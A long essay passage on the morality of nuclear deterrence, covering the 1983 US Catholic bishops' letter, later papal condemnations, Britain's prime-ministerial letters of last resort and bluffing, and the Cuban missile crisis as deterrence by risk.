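The bishops asked, "May a nation threaten what it may never do?" and whether it may possess what it may never use. They considered use first, and held that nobody may destroy a city, even after the enemy has destroyed one's own, and that no Christian may carry out orders aimed at killing noncombatants. They could not think of any situation that would justify starting a nuclear war, however small. They were also "highly skeptical" about limited retaliation. They doubted that leaders would know what was happening during a nuclear exchange, or that commanders could keep choosing their targets carefully, and they left the burden of proof on anyone who believed that such a war would stay limited.

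The bishops denied that any strategy for preventing nuclear war could rightly include an intention "to kill the innocent", which is WIP applied to deterrence. Whether the American deterrent was wrong under this principle depended on what the government intended, so the committee asked officials.

William Clark wrote in a letter of January 1983 that the United States did not target Soviet civilians "as such", and insisted that the phrase was not deliberately opaque. He said the threat was to the Soviet armed forces and the industry that could sustain a war. He added that it would be irresponsible to let the Soviets think they could protect such targets by putting them in populated areas. Caspar Weinberger gave similar assurances. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez did not believe these assurances, given what officials were telling Congress. The bishops were guarded, and wrote that the statements met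 the test of discrimination "in principle at least".

The bishops were much less satisfied about proportionality. They had learned that the American war plan identified 60 military targets in Moscow and some 40,000 in the Soviet Union. Officials admitted in conversation that they hoped to keep any nuclear exchange limited but were prepared to retaliate massively if necessary. The officials also agreed that even if both sides kept to military targets, a substantial exchange would kill almost as many people as a deliberate attack on cities. The bishops thought it would be perverse to justify a weapon that "unintentionally" killed a million people because they happened to live near a military target.

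### A strictly conditioned acceptance

After all this, readers might have expected a condemnation. The National Conference of Catholic Bishops instead arrived at "a strictly conditioned moral acceptance of nuclear deterrence", which it could not consider adequate as a long-term basis for peace. It set three main conditions:

1. Deterrence may serve only to prevent others from using nuclear weapons, so a government may not plan to fight a long nuclear war or to win one.
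2. A government should have enough weapons to deter and should not seek superiority.
3. Deterrence must be a step towards disarmament, and people should judge every new weapon or doctrine by whether it makes disarmament more likely.

The bishops drew practical conclusions from these conditions. They called for a halt to the testing, production and deployment of new nuclear weapons, for deep cuts on both sides, and for a complete ban on nuclear tests. They urged NATO to move towards a promise never to use nuclear weapons first. They also opposed missiles that could destroy the other side's protected silos but were easy to destroy, because such missiles are mainly useful in a surprise attack. Several experts put the new American MX missile in this class.

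The bishops ruled out aiming at cities. Aiming at missile silos spares more civilians, but they pointed out that it may convince the enemy that a first strike is coming and so make war more likely. They did not describe a set of targets that would let American planners avoid both objections.

People who urged the bishops to condemn deterrence outright had particularly stressed the danger that any use of nuclear weapons, deliberate or accidental, would escalate out of all proportion. The bishops declined, explaining that assessing this danger required highly technical judgments about hypothetical events and that they had not reached the same conclusion. They also cared about the independence of nations, which a balance of forces might protect. Their uncertainty about escalation answers an argument about risk, but it leaves open whether American leaders intended something that the bishops had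 just said nobody may intend.

### Accepting the principle, avoiding the conclusion

McMahan argues that the bishops' position is inconsistent. They accept that it is wrong to intend wrongful killing and recognize that some of the strikes American leaders conditionally intended would be wrong, at least because they would be disproportionate. It should follow that the policy of deterrence is wrong, yet the bishops say that they do not advocate unilateral disarmament. McMahan thinks anyone who holds an absolute version of the principle must support disarming at once, beginning with an announcement that the government will not use its nuclear weapons for any purpose.

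One reply is that the bishops prohibited only the intention to kill innocent people. If the government told them the truth, it intended to destroy military targets, and the civilian deaths would be foreseen side effects. The trouble is that a disproportionate attack is also wrong, and WIP covers every act one knows to be wrong. The summary published with the letter makes the connection explicitly: nobody may intend, as part of a deterrent strategy, any use that would violate either discrimination or proportionality. (The United States Catholic Conference warned that the summary was not part of the letter, so a defender could decline to be bound by it. It would be odd, though, to prohibit intending one kind of wrongful attack and permit intending the other.)

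To get round the difficulty, Paul Ramsey, who objected strongly to threatening cities, proposed threatening only military targets while letting the enemy know how many civilians would die as a side effect. "A threat of something disproportionate is not always a disproportionate threat," he wrote, because a threat causes fear, whereas an attack causes death. Gregory Reichberg, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, replies that whoever makes such a threat must be willing to bring about those deaths if it fails. His essay appears with a selection of Church documents in *Nuclear Deterrence* (Nebel and Reichberg 2015). Reichberg is right about a sincere threat. Nobody disputed Ramsey's point that a threat may do less harm than the act threatened, but a person who sincerely makes the threat still intends the act.

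The French bishops avoided the inconsistency by questioning the principle. In their own 1983 letter, they wrote that "threat is not use", and that it was not evident that the immorality of using the weapons made the threat immoral. They thought that a country faced with capitulation or a counter-threat chooses the lesser evil "without pretending that one is choosing a moral good". This position is much closer to Kavka's. It also shows that not all Catholic bishops thought they were committed to WIP, at least as a principle about threats.

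Perhaps the American bishops meant to accept only a better deterrent than the one their country had. They did say that they could not approve of every weapon and strategy. On this reading, the letter is consistent, but the bishops accepted very little. A government could keep its weapons and could perhaps intend a few small strikes on isolated forces, if anyone could show that the strikes would stay small. The strategist David Lonsdale, whom Reichberg cites as an opponent, complained that threats hedged in this way would not be credible, in which case the deterrent the bishops accepted might not work.

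### Paskins's affair

Barrie Paskins compared the West to an adulterer with a suicidal mistress to justify a slower withdrawal. The affair is wrong, but ending it abruptly would also be wrong. As McMahan reports, Paskins added that there are no "God-given rules of disengagement", so people must rely on fallible prudence as well as principle.

McMahan suspects that the comparison is persuasive partly because many people don't consider adultery absolutely wrong. If adultery is absolutely wrong, the man has fewer options than Paskins suggests. He can still visit the woman, pay her rent and find her a doctor, but he must stop sleeping with her now, even if continuing would keep her alive. By the same reasoning, a government must immediately give up its intention to destroy cities, though it may take years to dismantle its warheads.

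A different comparison makes a stronger case for delay. Suppose a kidnapper repents while driving his captives across a desert. He should take them to the nearest town rather than push them out of the van, even though this means confining them for another three hours. The confinement was wrong when it began, but he now continues it for their safety, and they would surely agree to it. A nuclear state could likewise argue that renouncing its deterrent overnight might tempt somebody into a war that would kill people on every side, including those its own missiles threaten.

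This seems the best defence of tolerating a wrong while withdrawing from it, and it justifies keeping the weapons for a time, but not the intention to use them. The repentant kidnapper no longer plans to hurt anyone. If he had resolved to shoot the captives should the police catch up with him, nobody would say he was withdrawing from his crime.

The bishops might also answer that they were only tolerating what other people did. Catholic tradition has long held that authorities need not suppress every wrong, and Reichberg quotes Thomas Aquinas as saying that the law should not prohibit all bad acts. A bishop who fears the consequences of sudden disarmament can decline to demand it without approving of the deterrent. This may clear the bishops of inconsistency, but it doesn't tell a president what he may intend, or help a Catholic officer in a missile silo. The officer knew from the letter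 that he must never carry out an order to kill noncombatants, so it is hard to see how he could keep promising to obey one while negotiations continued.

### From acceptance to condemnation

In 1993 the American bishops rejected any use of nuclear weapons, according to the Berkley Center's *Clear Moral Guidance Toward Nuclear Abolition*. Five years later, 75 of them condemned American deterrence policy altogether. They wrote that the bishops had accepted deterrence in 1983 only as an interim measure, on condition that the government take clear steps towards disarmament, and they judged that it had not done so. In 2006, according to the Holy See Mission, Pope Benedict XVI called the argument that nuclear arms provide security "completely fallacious".

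The Holy See, the Church's central government, came closest to an argument from intention in *Nuclear Weapons: Time for Abolition* (2014), a paper for a diplomatic conference in Vienna. It disputed the distinction moralists had often drawn between using nuclear weapons, which was forbidden, and possessing them to deter others, which was not. The Holy See argued that governments with nuclear arsenals actively prepare to use them. They draw up targeting plans, run drills and readiness checks, and screen the crews for conscientious objectors. On this view, the officials in charge have already accepted responsibility for using the weapons if deterrence fails, and they intend mass destruction.

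This is a good account of how an institution can have a conditional intention, since there would be no reason to screen crews for scruples unless they might have to fire. But it shows only that the intention is real, and the argument still needs WIP to conclude that having it is wrong. The Holy See seems to have taken the principle for granted. It also relied heavily on the arguments that the nuclear powers had not disarmed as they had promised, that the spread of the weapons had made deterrence less stable, and that the money could have gone to the poor. It allowed that possession might not be evil in itself, although it said that possession came "very close to being so".

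Reichberg, who wrote in support of the paper, defends the missing principle against Kavka. He argues that a leader who forms a deterrent intention may not want to retaliate, but she voluntarily puts herself in a position where she would probably commit a massacre if deterrence failed. If killing the innocent is always wrong, he says, so is being willing to do it to deter an attack. Kavka could accept this description of the leader but deny that it settles whether she should form the intention, because forming it may also prevent the attack. Reichberg also says that nuclear states should disarm together, because a state that disarmed alone would invite blackmail. McMahan's charge against the bishops therefore applies to Reichberg too, and more strongly, because he has explicitly called the threat unjustifiable.

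Pope Francis dropped the remaining allowance for possession on 10 November 2017, in a speech to a Vatican symposium on disarmament (Francis, 2017, *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the International Symposium*). Abolition 2000's *Pope Francis denounces nuclear weapons possession* quotes him as saying that the threat of using nuclear weapons, "as well as their very possession, is to be firmly condemned". He had just mentioned the catastrophic effects of any use on people and the environment, and the risk that an error would set off a weapon. He also complained that the cost of modernizing arsenals pushed the fight against poverty into second place, as the Archeparchy of Pittsburgh's *Peace, dialogue held hostage by nuclear weapons threat, pope says* reports.

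Francis's grounds differ from WIP, and so does his verdict. A state that had sincerely resolved never to fire its weapons would still run the risk of an accident, which worried Francis. WIP does not rule out such a state's policy, because nobody intends an accident. Francis condemned it, and he condemned bluffing too, much as the treaty banning nuclear weapons does. McMahan's alternative to WIP is closer to Francis's view because it also concerns risk, but he meant the risk that people would use the weapons deliberately.

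The Arms Control Association's *Papal Condemnation of Nuclear Deterrence and What Is Next* attributes the Church's new verdict on deterrence to a changed view of the facts. The Holy See had concluded that deterrence was no longer a step towards disarmament and had become an end in itself. Krol had said that the Church's verdict would change if hope for negotiations disappeared. This explanation requires no new moral principle, so Kavka's opponents can't claim the popes as clear allies. If intention had been the decisive objection, deterrence would have been just as wrong in 1982, when negotiations still had a chance.

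### *Magnifica Humanitas* and the just war

Pope Leo XIV reopened a broader question in May 2026 with his first encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching, called *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"). Its main subject is artificial intelligence, including its use in war. Love (2026) welcomed it in *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* as a call for citizens, engineers and governments to share in building peace instead of leaving the decisions to technology companies. But much of the argument among Catholics was about one sentence on just war theory in paragraph 192.

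The dispute began before the encyclical appeared. Leo had said that God never sides with people who "yesterday wielded the sword and today launch bombs", and Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson responded by invoking just war theory. The Jesuit magazine America (2026) complained that they invoked the theory without attending to its principles. In the encyclical, Leo raised a different question, whether the theory was still relevant.

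Catholic News Service's *Encyclical* reported that Leo had questioned whether the centuries-old framework remained valid in modern warfare, and it included the theologian Anna Rowlands's explanation of why she saw a significant development in Catholic thinking. Other Catholic writers put more emphasis on continuity. *America* wrote that the sentence had drawn "inordinate attention". The sentence opens with the words "Today, more than ever, without prejudice to", which leave an existing right in place. The National Catholic Register's *Can Wars Still Be Just?* compared the encyclical with older texts that allow for defence. The Second Vatican Council had distinguished military action "for the just defense of the people" from the attempt to subjugate other nations, and the Catechism of 1992, the Church's official summary of its teaching, discusses legitimate defence at length.

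The politicians' replies to Leo give each side some support. They show how easily people can invoke the theory to defend a war while ignoring its tests. But *America* appealed to those same tests when it criticized the politicians, and a Church that gave up the theory would need another way to explain what was wrong with a particular attack.

The dispute over just war theory matters less for nuclear deterrence than the headlines suggested. A right of defence never included a right to burn cities in revenge, as the American bishops said in 1983 while fully accepting just war theory. The prohibition on murder doesn't depend on that theory either, since it also applies in peacetime. The dispute matters more for small strikes on isolated military targets, which Quinlan and others had defended as just. If no modern war can meet the theory's traditional tests, those strikes are wrong too, and anyone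 who accepts the Wrongful Intentions Principle must give up the intention to carry them out. A state could then keep nuclear weapons only if it had no intention of using them at all.

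## Britain's letters of last resort: deterring by bluff

A British prime minister could meet that condition without telling anyone. Soon after taking office, each one writes four identical letters by hand, one for the commander of each of the Royal Navy's missile submarines. The letters contain orders to follow if a nuclear attack has destroyed the government and nobody is left to give any. A prime minister who writes "do not retaliate" doesn't intend to fire in that situation, and an enemy can't find out. The letters are therefore a good test of whether a state can deter by bluffing and so keep its weapons without breaking the Wrongful Intentions Principle (WIP).

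### How the letters work

Britain has kept at least one missile submarine hidden at sea since 1969. In *United Kingdom* (2019), a study of how orders reach the submarines, Rear Admiral John Gower explains that only the prime minister can order a launch. Gower used to be responsible for policy on this system at the Ministry of Defence. In a crisis, the prime minister may appoint deputies to make the decision if the prime minister dies. The letters of last resort are for use if the deputies are dead too, which Gower thinks a small country has to plan for. Britain and France agreed in July 2025 to work more closely on their nuclear forces, but UK Defence Journal reported that a defence minister had told Parliament the prime minister alone would still control the use of British weapons.

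Il Post's *Quattro lettere su cosa fare in caso di attacco nucleare* (2026) ("Four letters on what to do in a nuclear attack") describes how the letters are written and stored. The head of the armed forces and other officers bring several drafts to the prime minister's office, and the prime minister can use one or start from scratch. They also install a shredder for the unused drafts and notes, which nobody may keep. Each finished letter goes into a safe inside another safe aboard its submarine. David Cameron, prime minister from 2010 to 2016, recalled asking John Major, an earlier prime minister, how he had approached writing his.

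The government has never published the current rules for opening the letters, but an older version is public. In 1983 officials drafted a brief for whoever might replace Margaret Thatcher after that year's election, and Thin Pinstriped Line's *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (2024) quotes it at length. If there were signs of a nuclear attack on Britain, or if all naval broadcasts had been silent for four hours, the submarine's commander was to open an envelope from the head of the fleet. It contained the conditions for opening a second envelope, from the prime minister. Gower describes the present process as long and exhaustive. For decades, the submarine's ability to pick up BBC Radio 4 was one important sign that Britain still existed.

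When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened. Pashby (2026), in *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*, reports asking the Ministry of Defence whether old letters might ever become public. The ministry replied in July 2026 that neither it nor the Cabinet Office appeared to have kept any. It also had no documents about a prime minister's options, so the usual list comes from historians and journalists. The historian Peter Hennessy, cited by The Independent, says a prime minister can tell the commander to retaliate, not to retaliate, to put the submarine under the command of an ally such as the United States or Australia, or to use his own judgement.

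The 1983 brief explains why Britain needs the letters. If Britain made no plans for losing its entire government, "and should the Russians discover the fact", its deterrent would not be credible in all circumstances. This is a reason to have a letter in the safe, but not to put any particular order in it, because the Russians could find out that the letters existed without being able to read them. An attacker knows only that someone has given an order, which might be to do nothing. The letters therefore do not guarantee that if London falls, its attackers will fall too, contrary to the "dead man's switch" view described in the Prindle Institute's *The Letters of Last Resort and MAD Ethics*.

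### What leaders have said in public

In July 2016 the House of Commons debated whether to replace the submarines. George Kerevan, a Scottish National Party member, asked the new prime minister, Theresa May, whether she was prepared to authorize a nuclear strike that could kill 100,000 innocent men, women and children. "Yes," she said, adding that "our enemies need to know that we would be prepared to use it" (Parallel Parliament, *UK's Nuclear Deterrent Debate*, 2016). Earlier prime ministers had avoided the question (McSmith, *Theresa May says she would kill '100,000 men, women and children'*, 2016). The opposition leader, Jeremy Corbyn, repeated that he would not authorize a nuclear strike, and Energy Voice reported that he called it a threat of "mass murder".

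Two politicians gave franker answers in *The Human Button*, a 2008 BBC radio programme. James Callaghan, prime minister in the late 1970s, said he would have given the order if he had thought it necessary, but would never have forgiven himself. Denis Healey, defence secretary in the 1960s, might have had to decide in the prime minister's place. He said he would not have retaliated.

Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and announced £8.4 billion for the nuclear deterrent ten days later (Prime Minister's Office, *Burnham drives defence to deliver security and growth in every postcode*, 2026). He does not seem to have said publicly whether he would fire nuclear weapons. *We still know little about Andy Burnham's defence stance* (2026), a Spectator comment on his visit to the shipyard that builds the submarines, complained that little was known about his views on defence in general.

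Even if he did answer, his answer would be weak evidence of what he intends. Gower says the credibility of the deterrent depends on having a prime minister who will decide to launch when necessary, and that the government establishes this partly through the prime minister's public statements. A prime minister who was bluffing would therefore say the same thing as one who meant to fire. May was also slightly wrong that Britain's enemies need to know the prime minister would fire, because deterrence requires only that they believe she might.

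### "Do not retaliate"

Suppose a new prime minister agrees with the leader of Kavka's nation N that retaliating after a devastating attack would be wrong. She writes "do not retaliate", seals the envelopes and tells nobody. Since the letters take effect only if she is dead, she also resolves not to fire if she survives the attack. If she meant to retaliate while alive, she would not be bluffing. She keeps the submarines at sea, and when someone asks whether she would use them, she says yes or changes the subject.

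The prime minister's policy satisfies the Wrongful Intentions Principle because she intends to hold back. Deterrence is unaffected "whatever the PM has written", in Gower's words, because an adversary cannot rule out that she has ordered retaliation. She closely resembles the bluffing head of state McMahan imagined.

For the same reason, she isn't in a special deterrent situation, which Kavka defined as one where only a sincere intention is likely to deter. If a bluff would work just as well, there is no paradox to solve. The letters also remove one obstacle to bluffing that Kavka mentioned, the need for a group decision, because she decides alone and nobody else reads what she writes.

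The secrecy also makes it hard to defend a prime minister who writes "retaliate". Kavka defends the intention to retaliate by its autonomous effects, above all its effect on the rival, but the rival can't see what is in a sealed envelope. The table uses the earlier invented figures for N (100 million deaths from an attack and another 100 million from retaliation), with a 1% chance of attack whatever the letter contains.

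| What the prime minister writes | Does she intend retaliation? | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| "Retaliate" | Yes | 2 million |
| "Use your own judgement" (the commander fires half the time) | No, but she allows it | 1.5 million |
| "Do not retaliate" | No | 1 million |

The letter's order to retaliate adds a million expected deaths and prevents none. So on Kavka's own reasoning, a prime minister who thinks retaliation would be wrong should not order it, even if N's leader was right to intend it.

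There is another difference between them. N's leader can still change her mind when the attack comes, but the prime minister will be dead. If she writes "retaliate", her part in the killing is finished when she seals the envelope, so she can hardly say that she merely intended it. (Whether retaliation really would be wrong once the commander has opened the letter is a separate question, and some philosophers think it might not be.)

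### The people who would have to fire

McMahan's main objection to relying on a bluff is that even if the leader is bluffing, the people below the leader still intend to fire if ordered. A long chain of people controls nuclear weapons, and if all of them were bluffing or undecided, a potential enemy would soon find out. The armed forces must therefore choose people partly for their willingness to fire when ordered, and train them to do it.

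British practice supports him, because the Navy could hardly rehearse a launch with crews who had decided not to carry one out. In March 2025, Prime Minister Keir Starmer stood in the control room of HMS Vanguard during a drill in which the commanding officer told the crew to ready the missiles for launch (The Japan Times, 2025). Gower writes that every submarine on patrol goes through such drills fairly often, and that some of them continue to a simulated launch.

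The letters make the commander's intention less definite, since he doesn't know what his letter says. An executor who has promised to carry out a sealed will, whatever it says, doesn't yet intend to disinherit the widow, but in a sense he has already agreed to it. Likewise, a commander who would obey any order in the letter is willing to destroy a city, even if the order turns out to be "do not retaliate". Someone who applies WIP to the commander will not excuse him because of what the prime minister happened to write.

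It doesn't follow that the prime minister violates WIP. As Dworkin said of McMahan's bluffing leader, if she does wrong, it is by giving other people a bad intention. Condemning her for that requires a further principle, that it is wrong to make other people willing to do wrong. This principle is plausible, since a father who trains his sons to beat up anyone who insults the family wrongs them even if he is secretly determined to hold them back. But violating it is different from violating WIP, and McMahan uses the chain of command to argue against people who accept WIP and hope that a bluff will let them keep deterrence.

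Deputies also make bluffing difficult. If the prime minister is killed but a deputy survives, the deputy decides, and the letter stays in the safe. The prime minister must either accept that the deputy may retaliate or choose one who shares her view, as Healey might have. If she explains her reasons for choosing him, somebody else knows about the bluff.

### Voters, officials and the public act

McMahan also argues that a democracy cannot openly adopt a policy of bluffing. Politicians could not run for office promising to bluff, or promising not to decide. Citizens who support nuclear deterrence therefore authorize their leaders to have a real intention to retaliate, and have no right to assume they lack it. Many Britons seem to want their leaders to have this intention. After May's answer in the Commons, YouGov (2016) found that 59% of people would be prepared to launch a retaliatory strike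 if they were prime minister.

Stanley Benn went further and claimed that the public support needed for a credible threat would corrupt a whole society. McMahan considers this greatly overstated, because only a fairly small number of people must have the intention and the rest need only give the policy no thought, "which is in fact what most people do". But this makes his own claim about voters less convincing, because it is odd to say that people have authorized a massacre by not thinking about it. It is more accurate to say that British voters have authorized somebody to decide. It is public knowledge that the letters exist and that a prime minister may write "do not retaliate". A voter who supports the system on those terms can hope that the prime minister is bluffing, but McMahan is right that the voter can't count on it. Under his principle about risk, that uncertainty is enough to make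 the support questionable.

Finnis, Boyle and Grisez would reject the bluff for a different reason. If deterrence is a public act, as they hold, one leader's private reservation cannot change the intention behind it, just as a councillor who votes for a demolition cannot claim that he didn't intend the houses to come down. The prime minister asks Parliament to pay for the submarines, sends them to sea and lets the world believe that they will be used to retaliate against an attack. In their view, she is taking part in a murderous undertaking, whatever orders she has written in the letters.

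This is more persuasive about the American system they were describing than about the British one. Official British policy is that the prime minister's letter decides the response if the government has been destroyed. Because the policy leaves the decision to her, her order is not a private reservation about it. Unlike the councillor, who voted for the demolition, she has formally ordered that the strike not take place. The natural lawyers could still reply that Britain threatens retaliation while its government survives, and that officials prepare for it every day on the understanding that an order may come. If so, some officials have the forbidden intention and the prime minister helps them act on it, so the charge against her is again complicity.

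### If the secret gets out

A bluff is worth something only as long as the other side doesn't discover it, and the letters are well protected from discovery. Still, the prime minister may confide in a friend or keep a diary, and she may simply lie badly. The figures for N show how much this matters. Suppose that the rival finds out about the bluff with probability *q*, and that the chance of an attack then rises from 1% to 10%, as if there were no deterrent. The expected deaths from bluffing, in millions, are

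(1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × 10 = 1 + 9*q*.

With a sincere intention to retaliate, the expected death toll is 2 million, so the bluff is better if *q* is less than one in nine, or about 11%. If a leak is more likely than that, Kavka's problem returns, and the prime minister has a reason to want to have the real intention. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a bluff can be the better policy even if it might be detected.

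A conscientious bluffer must keep her secret for the rest of her life, even after leaving office. If several former prime ministers revealed that they had written "do not retaliate", an enemy would suspect that the current one had done the same. Healey's candour, though admirable, was therefore slightly bad for the deterrent. Corbyn couldn't have bluffed without first persuading people that he had changed his mind. If he had become prime minister, Britain might have had the same submarines and crews but a leader whom nobody feared, unless an enemy suspected him of lying about his pacifism.

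McMahan adds that the possibility of a bluff doesn't justify an actual policy unless there is reason to think its leaders are bluffing. He saw no sign that moral scruples restrained Ronald Reagan, and recalled that Truman, whom he thought morally more sensitive in some ways, had destroyed two cities under much less provocation than a nuclear attack. In Britain the letters, which are the most direct evidence of a prime minister's intentions, are destroyed. No one can show that any prime minister wrote "retaliate", but citizens will also never find out whether their country's deterrent is a bluff.

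### The leader who has not decided

Some prime ministers may be unable to say what they would do. They can put off the decision while they are alive, but they have to write something in the letter. Telling the commander to use his own judgement leaves the decision to him. The head of Britain's Bomber Command had similar power in the 1960s. He could order retaliation on his own responsibility if a nuclear attack had arrived before ministers had authorized a response.

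An undecided prime minister doesn't intend to retaliate, so she satisfies WIP. She is also more honest than the bluffer, because she can truthfully say she doesn't know whether she would fire. That uncertainty may be enough to deter an enemy. But she is more dangerous than the bluffer, because she may fire or leave the decision to a commander who will. In the table above, her letter leads to half a million more expected deaths than "do not retaliate".

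The Wrongful Intentions Principle cannot rank the undecided leader against the bluffer, who has privately ruled out a massacre, because neither has the forbidden intention. Kenny's stricter version can, because it forbids even keeping the option open and so condemns only the undecided leader. McMahan's principle about risk gives the same ranking for a different reason. That ranking seems right, even though the bluffer is the one who deceives people.

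### Threatening without intending

Britain's threat of nuclear retaliation is public, but the prime minister's actual intention is recorded in a letter locked in a safe. Philosophers of language can explain how the threat and the intention might differ with the concept of a speech act, which is something a person does by saying something, such as promising, ordering or apologizing.

*Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* (2018) classifies a conditional threat as both a commissive and a directive speech act. It is commissive because the speaker commits herself to doing something, as in a promise, and directive because she is trying to get the hearer to do something, as in an order. A warning is neither. In an example the article takes from Martin Gunderson, a dancer tells his partner that he will step on her foot unless she keeps time. He is warning her if he means he'll do it by accident, and threatening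 her if he means he'll do it on purpose. The threatener must also intend the other person to get the message, so someone who merely overhears a plan to punish her has not been threatened. A threat doesn't require words, since a state can make one by moving troops to a border.

The article maintains that a conditional intention underlies a threat, but it also counts bluffs as threats, because the bluffer aims to appear committed. These claims are consistent only if a threat must express an intention but need not be backed by one. Similarly, a man who promises to repay a loan without intending to has still made a promise. This also helps with the argument about the public act. Britain's announcements and patrols can publicly commit it to retaliating, as signing a loan agreement commits a borrower, without showing that the person who decides intends to retaliate.

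The comparison with promises also shows why the deceit in a bluff is less serious than it sounds. Unlike the lender whose borrower doesn't pay, an enemy cannot complain that Britain failed to bomb it. If the bluff works, the enemy has lost only an opportunity to commit an atrocity. Allies have a better complaint, because Britain's weapons are part of NATO's defences. The threat to an enemy is also an assurance to countries such as Norway and Poland, whose governments may plan their own defence around it. They can object that the prime minister has misled them, though they can hardly claim that she was obliged to carry out a massacre on their behalf. She can avoid telling anyone a direct lie by declining to answer questions about the letters, as most prime ministers have done.

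A bluff is coercive as well as deceitful. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* argues that coercion is not wrong in itself, since every legal system relies on it, but that it needs a justification. A threat is unjust, for example, if its target had little or no inclination to do the wrong it is supposed to prevent. By that test, coercing a hostile government is easy to defend. But the threat works partly by making that government fear for its people, who are frightened too. McMahan counts those who suffer psychologically from being held hostage among the present victims of deterrence, along with the poor, who lose the money spent on weapons. A bluff still harms both groups. People in the enemy's cities can't know that they are safe, and an empty threat costs as much as a sincere one because it requires real missiles.

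Secret orders not to retaliate may not be entirely safe, either. American weapons have coded locks that stop a crew from firing without authorization, but Gower confirms that British submarines have none, since a commander acting on a letter might have nobody left to send him a code. Each submarine therefore sails, he writes, with all the information needed for a launch. A commander who opens an envelope and reads "do not retaliate" will have just learned that his country has been destroyed and that his family may be dead. Only their willingness to obey a dead prime minister would stop him and his crew from firing anyway. A new prime minister's order also takes time to reach every submarine. Her predecessor's letters remain in force until hers arrive, so a submarine on patrol may for a time carry an order to retaliate that she would never have given. Her own letters will last only until the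 next prime minister replaces them, possibly with orders to retaliate.

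## The Cuban missile crisis: deterring by risk without a settled intention

Leaders can also deter with a danger that they have not decided to bring about and cannot fully prevent. This differs from the case of a prime minister who writes "do not retaliate", because she has made a decision and hidden it. The best-known example of deterring by risk is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to a nuclear war that neither government wanted. Schelling had already explained how the fear of such a war could work as a threat. His theory seems to offer another way to deter without violating the Wrongful Intentions Principle (WIP), since a state that only risks a massacre need not intend one.

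### What each side threatened

In *The Cuban Missile Crisis Revisited*, Sherwin describes how McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, came to President Kennedy's bedroom on the morning of 16 October to tell him that a spy plane had photographed nuclear missiles the Soviet Union had secretly placed in Cuba.

Kennedy responded publicly on 22 October by announcing a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine. According to Teaching American History's *Speech Announcing the Quarantine Against Cuba*, he also said the United States would regard a nuclear missile fired from Cuba at any country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack on itself, "requiring a full retaliatory response upon the Soviet Union".

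This was an ordinary deterrent threat, but it applied only if somebody fired the missiles, and Kennedy wanted them removed. He did not threaten to destroy Soviet cities if the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, left them in place, and such a threat would have been very hard to believe. He put pressure on Khrushchev by preparing for an invasion and sending warships to intercept Soviet vessels. By 24 October, most of the ships that might have been carrying weapons seemed to have slowed down or changed course, according to the History channel's *Cuban Missile Crisis*. American forces had gone to their highest alert of the postwar era.

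Three days later, in *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 27, 1962*, Khrushchev (1962) welcomed Kennedy's willingness to keep their ships apart and so avoid "irreparable and fatal consequences". He seems to have feared what an encounter at sea might lead to, regardless of what either leader wanted.

The crisis ended on 28 October, when the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw its missiles from Cuba. The United States agreed to remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey afterwards. Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010) explains that the second withdrawal was not supposed to look like a public trade for the first.

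### The submarine B-59

Four Soviet diesel submarines had set out for Cuba on 1 October, each carrying one nuclear torpedo that the Americans knew nothing about. The National Security Archive (2012) reports that the captains had oral instructions to use it if an American attack holed the hull. The submarines were unfit for tropical waters, and one crewman's diary describes intense heat, skin rashes, a lack of fresh water and men losing 30 to 40% of their weight. The American government had told Moscow that its ships would drop four or five harmless explosive charges to signal a submarine to surface. The captains later said they never received the message.

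On the night of 27 October, the submarine B-59 surfaced with exhausted batteries among American ships and aircraft. The National Security Archive (2022) published the only public account by Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, who was on board. He described planes flying 20 to 30 metres overhead, powerful searchlights, depth charges and more than 300 rounds of cannon fire. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, came up onto the conning tower and could not understand what was happening.

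Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, later said that Savitsky thought war had begun. Savitsky ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but he could not get below quickly because a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov was still on the tower and saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him, and nobody passed the order to the officer in charge of the torpedo.

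The evidence for the order is secondhand, because none of the men who reported it had witnessed the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov avoided the subject of nuclear weapons, but he said that a captain in that position might have dived by instinct, and that once he was under water nobody would have asked whether the plane had been firing at the submarine or past it. Even if Savitsky never gave the order, his mistake was dangerous, and neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev could have corrected it.

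Theodore Sorensen, one of Kennedy's closest aides, reported that the president put the chance of war between one in three and even. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, said many years later that Kennedy and Khrushchev were both rational and still came within a "hair's breadth" of war three times. Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *The Extortionist's Doctrine* quotes him as saying that only luck saved them. These are impressions, and a single crisis that ended peacefully is compatible with both a 2% and a 40% chance of war.

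### The threat that leaves something to chance

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, published two years before the crisis, Schelling asks how a state can deter by saying that it may retaliate, rather than that it will. Such a threat usually fails because a leader who says "I may" admits that she is still free to choose, and her opponent can guess that she will choose not to destroy her own country. Keeping an enemy unsure of one's motives therefore does little to deter.

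A leader who doesn't intend to go to war can still deter an opponent if the final decision is partly outside her control. War might start through a false alarm, a misunderstanding, a panicking officer or a hurried meeting whose outcome depends on who happens to be in the room. An opponent who is sure she doesn't want war can still fear that she will fail to avoid it. Schelling calls this "the threat that leaves something to chance".

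Schelling gives the example of two people in a rowing boat. If one says, "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both," the other won't believe it. If he starts rocking the boat so that it might tip over, the other will be more impressed, but the danger has to be real. Schelling also pictures the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper towards the bottom. A person could stand firmly at a cliff edge and decide whether to jump, but on this slope he may slip despite his best efforts and drag down the adversary roped to him.

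Schelling also explains why this tactic suits a demand like Kennedy's. To keep an opponent from starting something, a state can make a threat and wait. To make the opponent stop or undo something, it often has to begin the punishment and continue until the opponent complies. No state can sensibly do this when the punishment is sure to be catastrophic, but it can create a small risk of catastrophe and keep it going. The blockade did this, because somebody could make a mistake on each day that it lasted.

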